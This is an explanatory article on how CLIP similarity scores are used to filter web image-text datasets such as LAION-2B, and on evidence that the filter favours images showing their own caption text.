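# Images that contain their own caption, and why CLIP-score filtering of web datasets favours them

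## CLIP, its similarity score, and how web image-text datasets are filtered

An online bookshop shows the cover of a gardening manual, *The Small Vegetable Garden*, and the page's code captions the picture with the book's title. The image and caption form an image-text pair, the kind of data used to train many AI models that connect pictures with language. Researchers collect billions of these pairs from the web and discard most of them. To decide which to keep, they usually use CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP turns the image into one list of numbers and the caption into another, and a pair counts as a good match when the two lists point in similar directions.

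The book cover does well on this test. It may show a few vegetables, but it also has the words of its caption printed on it, and CLIP can read to some extent. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) sorted a widely used dataset of two billion pairs into groups of similar images. In the groups whose images contained the most text, the highest-scoring images included book covers, posters, advertisements and PowerPoint slides.

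### How CLIP learns to score a pair

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) describes CLIP as two neural networks trained together. An image encoder turns an image's pixels into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and a text encoder turns the caption into a vector of the same length. ViT-B/32, one of the smaller versions, uses a Vision Transformer that cuts the image into 32-by-32-pixel squares, and its vectors have 512 entries.

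These vectors are meaningless until contrastive training teaches the encoders to match images with their captions. OpenAI used batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs. Each batch has about 1.07 billion possible pairings of an image with a caption, of which only 32,768 are real. After each batch, the training procedure adjusts both encoders so that the vectors of real pairs move closer together and the vectors of wrong pairings move apart.

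In symbols, write s(i,j) for the similarity between image i and caption j, and τ for the "temperature", a positive number that the model learns along with everything else. The loss for image i, the quantity that training pushes down, is

−log [ exp(s(i,i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i,j)/τ) ]

where the sum runs over every caption in the batch. The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption. A mirror-image term does the same for each caption across all the images, and training minimises the average of the two.

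The task lets the encoder use any part of an image. To match a photograph of a dog in the snow with its caption, the encoder has to detect features of dogs and snow. For the gardening manual, the printed title identifies the right caption among 32,768 candidates much more reliably than a drawing of a bean plant could. Radford and colleagues list reading text in images among the skills CLIP acquired during training, though nobody had set it as a goal.

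The similarity s is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. For an image vector v and a caption vector t,

CLIP score = (v · t) / (|v| × |t|)

The top line multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The bottom line divides by their lengths, so only their direction affects the score. Here is an example with invented vectors of three numbers instead of 512. The cover's vector is v = (1, 2, 2), with length 3, and the title's is t = (6, 3, −2), with length 7. The top line is 6 + 6 − 4 = 8, and the score is 8/21, or 0.38. If the shop had captioned the picture "free delivery on all orders", the caption vector might have been (6, 2, −3), also of length 7. The top line would then be 6 + 4 − 6 = 4, and the score 0.19. At a temperature of 0.07, where OpenAI started training, that gap gives the title about fifteen times the weight of the delivery notice in the fraction above.

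Cosine similarity ranges from −1 to 1, but the CLIP scores of web image-text pairs fall in a narrow part of that range. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) reports that in a pool of 12.8 billion pairs, a ViT-B/32 score of 0.281 is enough to reach the top 30%. With ViT-L/14, a larger CLIP model, the cutoff for the top 30% is 0.243. A threshold chosen for one CLIP model therefore does not carry over to another.

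### From web page to published list

The best-known datasets built with this score come from LAION (Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network), a non-profit research organisation. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps by which a pair like the book cover enters the dataset.

LAION collected its image-text pairs from Common Crawl, an organisation that has archived public web pages since 2008 and publishes a new snapshot of about three billion pages roughly every month. LAION's scripts searched the snapshots' metadata files and extracted every image tag that had alt text, which was LAION's only source of captions. Alt text is the text a web page provides for when an image can't be displayed. Screen readers read it aloud to blind users, and search engines use it to index images.

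Much alt text makes a poor caption. Hong and colleagues cite a survey of the million most popular home pages in which 22.1% of images had no alt text, and 10.9% of those with alt text had filler such as "blank". Site owners also write alt text to improve their search rankings. Among the random samples printed in the LAION-5B paper, one caption is "BMW-M2-M-Performance-Dekor-Long-Beach-Blue-05". Another is the title of a book about Bible study, which is a fairly good caption by comparison.

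LAION then downloaded the images, dropped pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 KB of image data, and removed duplicates. For its first dataset, it counted two pairs as duplicates only if both the link and the alt text matched. The same image and caption could therefore enter more than once from different web addresses, as Schuhmann (2021) acknowledges in *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET*. For the later LAION-5B, LAION also used a language detector before the download to sort captions into English, other languages, and text too short or odd to classify. That last group often included names of products and places, and could include short book titles.

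LAION then ran each remaining image and its caption through OpenAI's ViT-B/32 CLIP model and computed the cosine similarity between their embeddings. For captions outside the English group, it used a multilingual variant of CLIP. It discarded pairs that scored below the threshold, which removed around 90% of some 50 billion candidates and left just under six billion.

LAION published its final dataset as a list. Each row contains a link to an image, its caption, width, height and CLIP score, and estimates of whether it is unsafe or has a watermark. The list does not include the images themselves. According to LAION's *Questions, answered*, the organisation discarded them after scoring, so anyone who wants to train a model has to download them again from the original sites.

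### Which threshold?

The CLIP-score threshold for LAION-400M was 0.3, according to both the dataset's paper, *LAION-400M* (Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues, 2021), and the announcement that preceded it. The announcement adds that 0.28 and 0.29 "also seemed okay in many cases", but the team chose the more conservative value. *T-MARS* (2023), a paper on keeping models from learning to read text in images, gives the threshold as 0.281. That figure probably comes from the 12.8-billion-pair pool, where it is the ViT-B/32 score that marks off the top 30%.

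The CLIP similarity threshold for LAION-2B was 0.28. The LAION-5B paper and the dataset's release announcement (Beaumont, 2022) both give this value for all English pairs and 0.26 for the rest.

Hong and colleagues write that curators chose such thresholds to do well on particular benchmarks. LAION instead describes people looking at pairs around various scores and judging how well the text fitted the picture. After choosing 0.3, the team annotated 3,456 pairs from LAION-400M and found three bad captions. Checking only whether text and picture match could not have warned LAION about images that contain their own captions, because a cover captioned with its title would pass.

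### The datasets and the models

OpenAI has never released WebImageText, the set of 400 million image-text pairs on which it trained CLIP. It collected the pairs by searching for text that contained any of 500,000 queries, most of them from Wikipedia, and took at most 20,000 pairs per query. It could not filter the pairs by CLIP score because it had not yet trained CLIP.

LAION-400M appeared in August 2021 as an open substitute for CLIP's training set, and is the same size. LAION-2B is the English part of LAION-5B, which followed in March 2022.

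CommonPool is part of DataComp, a benchmark in which participants compete to choose the best training data while the training code stays fixed. Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023, *DataComp*) drew it from Common Crawl snapshots from 2014 to 2022 and applied no CLIP-score threshold. They did remove sexually explicit images, threatening or obscene text and near-copies of test images, and they blurred faces. CommonPool is still the closest public dataset to a raw pool, meaning the image-text pairs before CLIP-score filtering. LAION did not keep its own raw pool, so nobody can examine the roughly 44 billion pairs it rejected. DataComp-1B is the DataComp team's best selection from CommonPool.

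| Dataset | Maker | Pairs | Model that scored the pairs | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebImageText | OpenAI | 400 million | none | search queries |
| LAION-400M | LAION | 413 million | OpenAI CLIP, ViT-B/32 | score of at least 0.3 |
| LAION-2B | LAION | 2.32 billion | OpenAI CLIP, ViT-B/32 | score of at least 0.28 |
| CommonPool | DataComp | 12.8 billion | scores supplied, none used to select | no threshold |
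| DataComp-1B | DataComp | 1.4 billion | OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L/14 | top 30% by score, and resemblance to ImageNet images |

Curators filter by CLIP score because it improves results on the tests they care about. The standard test is zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. A model that has not been trained on ImageNet labels each photograph with the class name whose vector is closest to the photograph's. Gadre and colleagues trained one CLIP model on all of CommonPool and another, with the same amount of compute, on the 30% of pairs that scored highest. The first reached 72.3% accuracy and the second 76.4%. In smaller experiments, random subsets of the pool never beat the whole, so the gain comes from which pairs the score selects.

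"OpenAI CLIP" means the models that OpenAI trained on WebImageText and released publicly. OpenCLIP is an open-source reimplementation of the training code, and the name also covers the models trained with it. Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, trained a series of these on LAION-400M and LAION-2B, with the same architectures as OpenAI's and a closely matched recipe. They attribute the remaining differences in behaviour mainly to the training data, which makes the two families useful to compare. The families are not independent, though, because LAION used OpenAI CLIP to select the pairs on which OpenCLIP was trained. Below, OpenCLIP mostly means the version trained on LAION-2B.

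### Writing inside images

Embedded text is any writing visible in an image, such as a shop sign, a watermark, the slogan on a T-shirt or the title on a cover. A rendered-caption pair is an image-text pair whose image shows at least one word of its own caption, even if that word is only "the". Lin and colleagues call the caption in such a pair a "parrot caption". They also use a finer measure, the caption overlap rate, which is the fraction of the caption's distinct words that also appear in the image. For *The Small Vegetable Garden* the rate is 1, and if the shop adds "paperback" to the caption it falls to 4/5.

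Text spotting ordinarily means using dedicated software to find and read the words in an image, as Lin and colleagues did to detect embedded text. Applied to CLIP, the term means more loosely that lettering in an image moves the image's vector closer to those of captions with the same words. CLIP does not output the words themselves.

A rendered-caption pair is correctly labelled, since the title does describe the cover, but its high CLIP score may reflect very little besides the lettering. Lin and colleagues found writing in more than half of the LAION-2B images they examined. It is unclear how much of that reflects the web and how much the CLIP-score threshold. It is also unclear what a new model learns from the kept pairs, including whether it gets better at reading text and worse at recognising other visual content, and whether using that model as the next filter would strengthen the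 preference. Other ways of selecting data might treat the same images differently.

OpenAI's CLIP model and LAION's thresholds are both public, so anyone can calculate how an image and its caption will score before putting them online. Could an attacker get a picture into a training set by writing its caption on it, and how would the pair affect a model trained on it?

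## How many web images contain their own caption

About a third of the images in LAION-2B show at least one word of their caption. Lin and colleagues found this by running text-reading software on 1.985 billion images, about 86% of the dataset. The rest had probably disappeared from the web by then.

The researchers grouped the images by appearance by compressing each image's CLIP vector from 512 numbers to 256 and applying k-means clustering. This method places a chosen number of centres among the vectors and assigns each image to the nearest one. They used 4,000 clusters, then merged them into 100 to make the chart readable. The clustering doesn't affect the totals. All 100 merged clusters contained some images with writing, so embedded text isn't confined to book covers and posters.

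They spotted the text with DeepSolo, a neural network that outlines each piece of text in an image and outputs the characters inside it.

### From letters to an overlap rate

For each pair, the procedure collects the distinct words of the caption in one set, C, and the distinct words that DeepSolo read in the image in another, W. Then

caption overlap rate = |C ∩ W| / |C|

Here C ∩ W is the set of words in both C and W, and the bars give the number of words in a set. For example, one LAION-2B image has the caption "Be Mine Wall Clock", and DeepSolo detected the words "Be" and "Mine" in the image. C has four words and W contains two of them, so the rate is 2/4, or 0.5.

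Lin and colleagues call this an intersection over union, but the denominator of a true intersection over union would count every distinct word in the caption or the image. If the clock face also had the numbers 1 to 12 on it, the union would contain 16 words and the result would be 2/16. Their rate stays at 0.5 however much other text the image contains.

The longer version of the paper by Lin and colleagues lists more matches. "Best Sheep Trainer Alive Frosted Glass Mug" has a rate of 4/7 because only the four-word slogan appears on the mug. For "Nobody Knows But You by Anica Mrose Rissi", DeepSolo found every word except "by", which gives 7/8.

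The published steps split text only at spaces and keep capitals and punctuation, so "Clock" and "clock," would count as different words. The actual program probably cleaned the text first, since it found six matching words in the caption "how-to-make-bubbles-that-bounce", which has no spaces and would otherwise have counted as one word.

### The LAION-2B totals

DeepSolo found writing in 1,083,896,427 of the 1,985,284,122 images, or 54.6%. In 663,600,432 pairs, at least one of the words it read matched a caption word exactly. These rendered-caption pairs make up 33.4% of all pairs and 61.2% of those with writing in the image.

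The average caption overlap rate across all pairs is 15.4%, counting pairs with no match as zero. Dividing by 33.4%, the share of pairs with a match, gives an average of 46% among rendered-caption pairs. A typical pair may not be near that average, because Lin and colleagues found that many of these images share only a few words with their captions, while a large number show almost the whole caption. They also found that captions are more likely to repeat large lettering than small.

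Much of the text in these images probably covers only a small area. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) scored 39 million high-resolution LAION images from 0 to 1 by how much of each image the text covers. About 92% fell into the lowest of ten bands, where the mean score was 0.01. That band includes both images with no text and images with a little, so we can't use it to check the 54.6% figure.

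Lin and colleagues also calculated the overlap with fuzzy matching, which allows for misspellings, and the average rose from 15.4% to 30.5%. They used Levenshtein distance, the number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one word into another. If DeepSolo had misread "Mine" on the clock as "Mlne", the exact rate would have fallen from 2/4 to 1/4, but fuzzy matching would still have counted the word because the distance is only 1. If DeepSolo misread about half of all matching words, recovering them would be enough to double the average.

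But fuzzy matching can also pair unrelated words, such as "Mine" and "Wine", which differ by one letter. The paper gives no cutoff for how similar two words must be, and the matching may even give partial credit to words that are only somewhat alike. The abstract says that around 30% of caption words appear in the images, which is the fuzzy-matching figure for the whole dataset.

The introduction to the longer version wrongly says that over 90% of captions share a word with their image. By the paper's own count, DeepSolo found no writing in 45% of the images, so at most 55% of the captions could have a match. The introduction to the version published at ECCV 2024 says "over 60%" and limits the claim to images with writing, which agrees with the 61.2% above. Lin and colleagues' conference slides give 33.4% of all captions. No count in the paper supports the 90%, which may have been a slip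 or may refer to some looser kind of match among images with writing.

### Five hundred pairs judged by eye

Software can establish that a word appears in both the image and the caption, but not whether the rest of the image relates to the caption. *T-MARS* sorted 500 random LAION pairs by hand into five categories. The margins in the table below are 95% margins of sampling error, calculated as 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) for a proportion p in a sample of n.

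| What matches the caption | Share of pairs | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Visual content; the image has no writing | 46.7% | ±4.4 |
| Visual content; the writing is unrelated, such as a website's name | 9.8% | ±2.6 |
| Both visual content and writing | 19.1% | ±3.4 |
| Writing alone, as on many book covers | 20.7% | ±3.6 |
| Nothing, often because the image link is dead | 3.7% | ±1.7 |

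An image captioned "vintage wine" that shows a wine bottle with "vintage" on its label is part of the 19.1%, because a model could learn from it what a wine bottle looks like. In the 20.7%, only the text in the image relates to the caption.

Together these two groups make up 39.8% of the sample, with a margin of error of 4.3 points, so the share in the whole dataset plausibly lies between 35.5% and 44.1%. The researchers drew two more samples of 100 pairs each, and the proportions were within two or three points of those in the first. A sample of 100 has a margin of error of almost ten points, so such close agreement is partly luck. These margins don't account for mistakes of judgement, such as disagreement over whether a small drawing on a book cover matches the title.

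The machine count of 33.4% is just below this range, but the two studies measure different things. Lin and colleagues required one identical word, even a trivial one. The T-MARS researchers asked whether the writing as a whole was related to the caption. A photograph of a hotel pool with "the" on a distant sign could meet only the first test, and one with a brand name in ornate lettering that DeepSolo misreads could meet only the second. If single common words were inflating the machine count, it should exceed the hand count. It is lower, which suggests that the software misses many matches a person would see.

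The hand labels also provide a check on text-reading software. The T-MARS team used a software library called MMOCR to read the text in the images, then applied a rule from Radenovic, Dubey and colleagues (2023), in *Filtering, Distillation, and Hard Negatives for Vision-Language Pre-Training*. The rule flags an image if at least five consecutive characters of its text match the caption. Of the 199 pairs in which a person saw matching writing, the rule missed 29, or about 15%. It missed 22% of the pairs where the visual content also matched the caption, and 8% of those where only the writing matched. It also flagged 11% of the images whose writing the researchers had judged unrelated to the caption.

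In most of the failures the T-MARS paper illustrates, the software finds the text but gets the letters wrong. DeepSolo has trouble with crowded images of more than 100 words, which Lin and colleagues estimate make up about 2% of the dataset. Radenovic and colleagues found that their own text reader failed mainly on languages other than English.

Even the same rule gives widely varying results. It flagged about 35% of the 500 hand-labelled pairs but removed only 13.6% of the LAION pairs in the T-MARS training experiments. These figures are hard to reconcile, and the smaller one looks too low. Radenovic and colleagues inspected examples and estimated that up to about 30% of LAION images display part of their caption. Their rule removed 32% of a set of LAION-2B pairs, reducing it from 642 million to 438 million. That set was not a random sample either, because they had already removed captions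 that mentioned no action, partly to get rid of product listings.

Apart from the 13.6% figure, these estimates of the share of LAION pairs in which text in the image matches the caption are between 30% and 40%. The estimate of how often that text is the only part of the image that matches comes only from the 500 hand-labelled pairs.

### Datasets made in other ways

To estimate how common such pairs were before LAION applied its threshold, Lin and colleagues ran their procedure on two other datasets, because the raw pool no longer exists. CC12M (Conceptual 12M) contains web images with captions taken from alt text, as LAION does, but its makers selected the pairs by rules rather than with CLIP. MMC4 (Multimodal C4) places images among the passages of longer web texts, and its makers used CLIP to match each image to a passage.

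Two entries seem to be swapped in the published figures for both CC12M and MMC4. An image without writing has an overlap rate of zero, so the average over all images must equal the average over images with writing multiplied by the share that have writing. This holds for LAION-2B, where 28.24% × 0.546 is 15.42%. For CC12M, the published 15.94% for images with writing gives an average of 5.9% over all images, but the published average is 6.21%. The figures agree if 15.94% is swapped with the 16.75% listed as the fuzzy average over all images. The same swap fixes the MMC4 figures. The table makes both swaps, which leave the exact averages over all images as published.

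| | LAION-2B | CC12M | MMC4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 1,985 million | 9.2 million | 527 million |
| Images with writing | 54.6% | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Exact overlap, all images | 15.4% | 6.2% | 2.9% |
| Exact overlap, images with writing | 28.2% | 16.8% | 5.8% |
| Fuzzy overlap, all images | 30.5% | 15.9% | 15.7% |
| Fuzzy overlap, images with writing | 55.8% | 43.0% | 31.3% |

With the figures in this order, fuzzy matching looks less reliable. It doubles the exact rate in LAION-2B and multiplies it by more than five in MMC4, whereas it should raise the rate by a similar factor in every dataset if it mainly recovered misread words. Among images with writing, it adds between 25 and 28 percentage points in all three datasets. We would expect a nearly constant increase like this if much of the fuzzy score came from chance resemblances between words. The exact rate undercounts, but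 it is better for comparing datasets.

By that measure, the overlap in LAION-2B is about two and a half times that in CC12M. This is because LAION images are 1.5 times as likely to contain writing, and that writing covers 1.7 times as large a share of the caption.

MMC4's rate is low mostly because its text passages are long. Two matching words make up 50% of a four-word caption but only 5% of a 40-word passage. MMC4 also used CLIP to match images with text, so it can't show what the web looks like without CLIP.

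CC12M is the better comparison, and the difference is in the direction we would expect if the CLIP-score threshold favoured rendered-caption pairs. Removing the writing from LAION images also lowers their CLIP scores considerably, which makes this plausible. But CC12M came from a different collection of web pages than LAION's raw pool, and its makers applied their own rules, which may have removed product listings and book titles, the sort of caption that repeats what is printed on an object. Some of CC12M has also gone missing. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) reports that it had 12.4 million pairs at release, so Lin and colleagues examined about three-quarters of it. If shops take their pictures down sooner than other sites do, the surviving images would contain less packaging and fewer covers than the original set.

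The LAION-2B count is compatible with the filter strongly favouring rendered-caption pairs or not favouring them at all. LAION kept about one candidate in ten, so 1,000 raw pairs would leave about 100, of which 33 would be rendered-caption pairs. If there were 330 rendered-caption pairs in the original 1,000, they survived at the same rate as the rest. If there were only 100, then 33% of them survived, compared with 7% of the other pairs (67 of 900). Distinguishing these cases requires a count from before the filtering.

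Writing is also common in web images that have not been filtered by CLIP score. *Less is More* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examined 1.1 billion image-text pairs, mostly from Apple's own crawl, which followed the collection methods of OpenAI's CLIP and Google's ALIGN. The text detector CRAFT found writing in about 40% of the images. CRAFT locates text but does not read it, so the count does not show how many images contain their own caption.

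*Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) reports a higher figure for two billion images from MetaCLIP, a dataset that imitates OpenAI's search-query method and has no CLIP-score threshold. SmolVLM2, a small model that answers questions about images, classified 50.3% of them as containing readable text. Only 1.3% met a stricter test for charts, tables and documents, so most of the writing must be of other kinds. The paper's goal was to change the mix of training data rather than to measure it accurately, but 50.3% is close to LAION-2B's 54.6%, so the presence of writing alone is weak evidence of what the threshold does. The evidence that the threshold raises the share of images containing their own captions is the greater overlap between writing and captions, and CC12M is the only comparison dataset for that overlap that was built without CLIP.

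CommonPool would allow a much better test, since it includes CLIP scores but was not filtered by them. The test would run text recognition on a random sample of the pool and compare how much the text in the images overlaps with their captions above and below a CLIP-score cutoff. Nobody appears to have published this comparison. *HYPE* (2024), a paper about another way of filtering image-text data, observes that images with higher CLIP scores tend to contain text, but it bases this on example images from the smallest version of the pool rather than a count.

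## Why a similarity threshold keeps images that contain their caption

CLIP gives each image-caption pair a single score, and both the picture and any writing in it can raise that score. In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI found individual neurons in CLIP's image encoder that responded both to a thing and to its written name. One neuron responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the printed word "spider". The researchers also stuck handwritten labels on objects, and CLIP classified each object as whatever its label said, according to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper about fooling household robots.

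A photograph of a spider and a white page with the word "spider" on it can both have vectors close to that of the caption "spider". A filter that uses only the cosine between the image and caption vectors cannot distinguish these two kinds of match.

### How writing gets into the image vector

ViT-B/32, the CLIP model that LAION used as its filter, turns each square of an image into a token, a list of numbers that the network updates layer by layer. It also adds a class token, which belongs to no square and whose final state becomes the image vector. Components called attention heads carry information between tokens. Each head gives the tokens weights that add up to 1, which determine how much information it takes from each token. Writing in the image can affect the CLIP score only if some head carries information about it from the squares to the class token.

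Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, traced this transfer in CLIP models of several sizes. They took photographs from 100 ImageNet classes and printed the name of a wrong class at a random spot on each. For every layer, they trained two simple classifiers on the class token, one to name the object and one to name the printed word. The object became gradually easier to identify through the layers. The word was hard to identify in the early layers, then became much easier in the second half of the network. By the last layer, the word classifier was correct more than 99% of the time in every model.

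To find the heads responsible, Hufe and colleagues printed text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs that had contained very little writing, then measured how much of each head's attention went to that strip. In ViT-B, the smallest model, most heads gave the strip no extra attention. A few scored more than two standard deviations above the average, all in the second half of the network. The printed word became easy to identify only after the layers containing these heads.

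A head may attend to the writing without passing anything on, so the researchers also removed heads' contributions to the class token. They started with the heads that attended most to writing and kept a removal if it helped the model name objects despite the misleading words. They stopped before accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by a full percentage point. Removing at most 10.1% of any model's heads raised accuracy on the mislabelled photographs by up to 22 points. In another test, they forced the same heads to take more or less of their input from the image squares, and the printed word's influence rose and fell accordingly.

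In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) found separate heads for reading words and recognising objects in the last fifth of CLIP's layers. They broke each head's output into recurring patterns and collected the images that activated each pattern. In the object-recognising heads, images that activated the same pattern looked alike; one group showed Siamese cats. The images grouped by the word-reading heads had little in common except similar lettering, such as "Tamron" and "Tabor".

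Liu and colleagues then suppressed the reading heads in five models. On one set of photographs of objects with misleading labels, average accuracy at naming the object rose from 45.6% to 82.4%. On ordinary photographs it fell only from 81.5% to 80.5%. So the models had recognised many of the mislabelled objects, but the writing had affected the final vector more than the objects had.

Both teams studied OpenCLIP models trained on LAION data, not the OpenAI model used to select that data. Goh's labels show that OpenAI's models also recognise written words in images. They probably do so in a similar way, but the two teams' experiments don't establish which heads in OpenAI's models are involved.

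### Painting over the words

Lin and colleagues measured how much the text in LAION-2B images contributes to their CLIP scores by painting over the text and scoring the images again with OpenAI's ViT-B/32, using the same captions. DeepSolo, the software they had used to count the text, outlined each piece of it, and an inpainting algorithm filled in the outlined areas from the surrounding pixels. The score drop on text removal is the CLIP score of the original image minus that of the inpainted image.

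They made two versions of each image, one with all the writing painted over and one with only the words that also appear in the caption painted over. Painting over part of an image can lower its score whatever is underneath, so for each version they also made a control by painting patches on the same image in the shapes and positions of text from a different image.

| Images | Mean CLIP score | Change from the originals with writing |
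|---|---|---|
| No writing found | 0.3223 | |
| Writing left in place | 0.3358 | |
| All writing painted over | 0.2974 | −0.0384 |
| Random patches, control for all writing | 0.3260 | −0.0098 |
| Only caption words painted over | 0.2993 | −0.0365 |
| Random patches, control for caption words | 0.3341 | −0.0017 |

Subtracting the effect of the random patches leaves a drop in CLIP score of 0.0286 for all writing and 0.0348 for the caption words. These drops are large, because the average image with writing scores only 0.0558 above LAION-2B's threshold of 0.28. The caption words account for more than three-fifths of that margin.

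The controls rule out that the scores fell only because painting damages images. Painting over just the caption words lowers the score almost as much as painting over all the text, so the advantage can't come mainly from lettering in general. Lin and colleagues suggest that the small remaining difference arises because painting over all the text covers a larger area, and because DeepSolo may have misread some caption words and left them visible in the caption-only version.

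Random patches are an imperfect control. A label usually sits on the product itself, so painting over it can remove part of the object, while a random patch may land on empty background. Other errors make the measured effect too small. Some random patches cover caption words, and DeepSolo misses some text, which leaves readable words in images that should have none.

The drop for caption words appears to be an average over all images with writing, including the 39% in which DeepSolo found no matching word, so there was nothing to paint over. If so, the average drop among images with at least one matching word is larger, about 0.0365/0.612, or 0.06.

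With their writing painted over, these images have a CLIP score of 0.2974, compared with 0.3223 for images that never had writing. We would expect this gap from a threshold, since an image that gets part of its score from words can pass with a less relevant picture. But the gap could also exist before any filtering, because the artwork on a book cover, for example, often has little to do with the title.

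Some images score higher without their writing. Lin and colleagues show a bag with the name "EMILY" on it, where the name distracts from the match between picture and caption. Watermarks can have the same effect. We can roughly estimate how common this is from the samples that the researchers chose by score drop. Images whose scores rose after text removal had originally averaged 0.319, and the others 0.339. For the two groups together to average 0.3358, the first must make up about 16% of the images with writing:

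0.16 × 0.319 + 0.84 × 0.339 = 0.3358

This assumes that both samples are representative and that the averages were calculated in the same way.

Making the lettering larger did not usually raise the score, and even small lettering could largely determine it. A caption printed in a corner may therefore raise the score about as much as one printed across the whole image.

Images also get higher CLIP scores for containing words from their captions in CC12M, a dataset that was not filtered with CLIP. Lin and colleagues found that painting over those words lowered the dataset's average score from 0.3021 to 0.2892. That average covers every image, but only 37.1% of them contain text. Dividing the drop of 0.0129 by that share gives 0.035 per image with text, almost the same as in LAION-2B. Painting over all the text lowered the average slightly less, to 0.2912, perhaps because this also removed distracting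 words.

Lin and colleagues conclude from the small overall drop that CC12M is not strongly biased towards captions that repeat the text in the image. This is a fair description of the dataset, but the similar drop per image suggests that CLIP favours matching words about as much in CC12M as in LAION. The CC12M figures have no random-patch control, so part of the 0.035 drop comes from painting over part of the image, whether or not it contains text.

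### Single words on a blank background

Lin and colleagues also measured CLIP scores for images that contained only text. They printed each of the 400,000 most common words in LAION-2B captions on a plain background, in four combinations of black, white and grey, and used the word itself as the caption. With OpenAI's ViT-B/32, the average score was 0.317, with a standard deviation of 0.030.

That is above LAION-2B's threshold of 0.28, and only slightly below the 0.3223 that LAION's images without writing average with their own captions. If we assume that the scores follow a normal distribution, we can estimate how many of the words would pass. The threshold is this many standard deviations below the mean:

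(0.317 − 0.28) / 0.030 = 1.23

About 89% of a normal distribution lies above that point. At LAION-400M's threshold of 0.3, the share would be about 71%. If the real distribution is lopsided, these percentages will be somewhat off, but the average alone shows that a picture isn't necessary for a passing score.

The blank background and short captions don't seem to explain the high scores. A CLIP model that Lin and colleagues trained on LAION images without detected writing averaged only 0.163 on the same test. Scores from different CLIP models are not strictly comparable, but this is a large gap.

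Rare words scored slightly higher than common ones. They also tend to be longer, and longer words scored higher too. The researchers suggest that this is because CLIP's text encoder first cuts captions into fragments, and a long word may produce a more distinctive set of fragments than a short one. Training could have the same effect, since an unusual surname on a book cover identifies the right caption in a batch far better than the word "new" does. Words taken from matches between images and captions also scored higher than words taken from captions in general.

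For two-word phrases, scores gradually fell as the text became extremely long. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that CLIP processes written text word by word, and suggest that it treats the text much like a "bag of words", in which order hardly matters. An image could then score higher for containing scattered fragments of its caption. In a LAION-2B image captioned "Bon Jovi Poster from Arco Arena on 15 Mar 93: 11 x 17", DeepSolo matched the words "Bon Jovi", "Arco Arena" and "15".

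Most web images are harder for CLIP to match to their captions than these test images. Web captions usually include words that don't appear in the image, and everything in the image besides the lettering also affects the score. Some of the test pairs would also fall below LAION's minimum caption length, and perhaps its minimum file size.

### From higher scores to a larger share

A higher score changes what a dataset contains only if it lifts a pair above the threshold, so the effect depends on how often each kind of pair passes.

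Suppose that the raw pool contains N pairs, of which a fraction p are rendered-caption pairs. Let a be the fraction of these that pass the threshold, and b the fraction of all other pairs that pass. The filter then keeps Npa rendered-caption pairs and N(1 − p)b others. Dividing the first number by the total cancels N:

share after filtering = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

If a equals b, the share stays at p, however strict the threshold is. If a is larger, the share grows. The change is easier to see in odds, the number of rendered-caption pairs for each other pair. Filtering multiplies the odds by a/b:

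odds after filtering = p/(1 − p) × a/b

In an example with invented numbers, a filter keeps pairs that score at least 0.28, and 1,500 of the 10,000 pairs in the pool are rendered-caption pairs. The scores of the other 8,500 follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.22 and a standard deviation of 0.045, so about 9% of them, or 765, pass. The rendered-caption pairs have the same distribution, except that the writing in their images adds 0.035 to every score, so about 29% of them, or 435, pass. Rendered-caption pairs make up 15% of the pool but 36% of the 1,200 pairs that pass.

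In this example, adding 0.035 to the score triples the pass rate because the threshold is far above the average. Few ordinary pairs score that high, but many more fall short by less than 0.035 and would pass with the addition. If the threshold were at the average of 0.22, about 50% of ordinary pairs and 78% of rendered-caption pairs would pass, and the rendered-caption share would rise only from 15% to about 22%. A filter that discards 90% of its candidates, as LAION's did, can therefore turn a small score advantage into a large change in the makeup of the data.

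Hong and colleagues measured pass rates of this kind for other categories in a small version of CommonPool. In one comparison, they sorted pictures of single faces by apparent gender. The filter kept 608 of 2,444 pairs in the female group (24.9%) and 847 of 3,070 in the male group (27.6%). According to the formula, the female share should fall from 44.3% to 41.8%, which matches the observed 608 of the 1,455 pairs that passed. Nobody knows p, a or b for rendered-caption pairs in LAION's raw pool.

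Rendered-caption pairs make up 33.4% of the filtered dataset by the exact word count. From this, the formula gives their share of the raw pool for any assumed ratio of pass rates. If they were twice as likely to pass as other pairs, they made up about 20% of the pool, and if they were five times as likely, about 9%. We can't work out the ratio from the average score drop alone, because it also depends on how many pairs were close to the threshold.

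### Evidence from pairs that had already passed

Lin and colleagues could study only pairs that had already passed LAION-2B's threshold of 0.28. When they painted over all the writing in the images, the average score was still above the threshold, at 0.2974. The experiment shows that writing raises scores, but the averages don't show how many pairs would have failed without the writing.

Many individual pairs could fall below 0.28 even though the average is above it. The paper gives a margin of 0.0197 for the average of 0.2974 but doesn't define the margin. It probably describes variation between the averages of image clusters, so we can't use it to calculate how many pairs would fail. Some margins in the same comparison are as small as 0.005, which is implausibly narrow for the scores of individual pairs.

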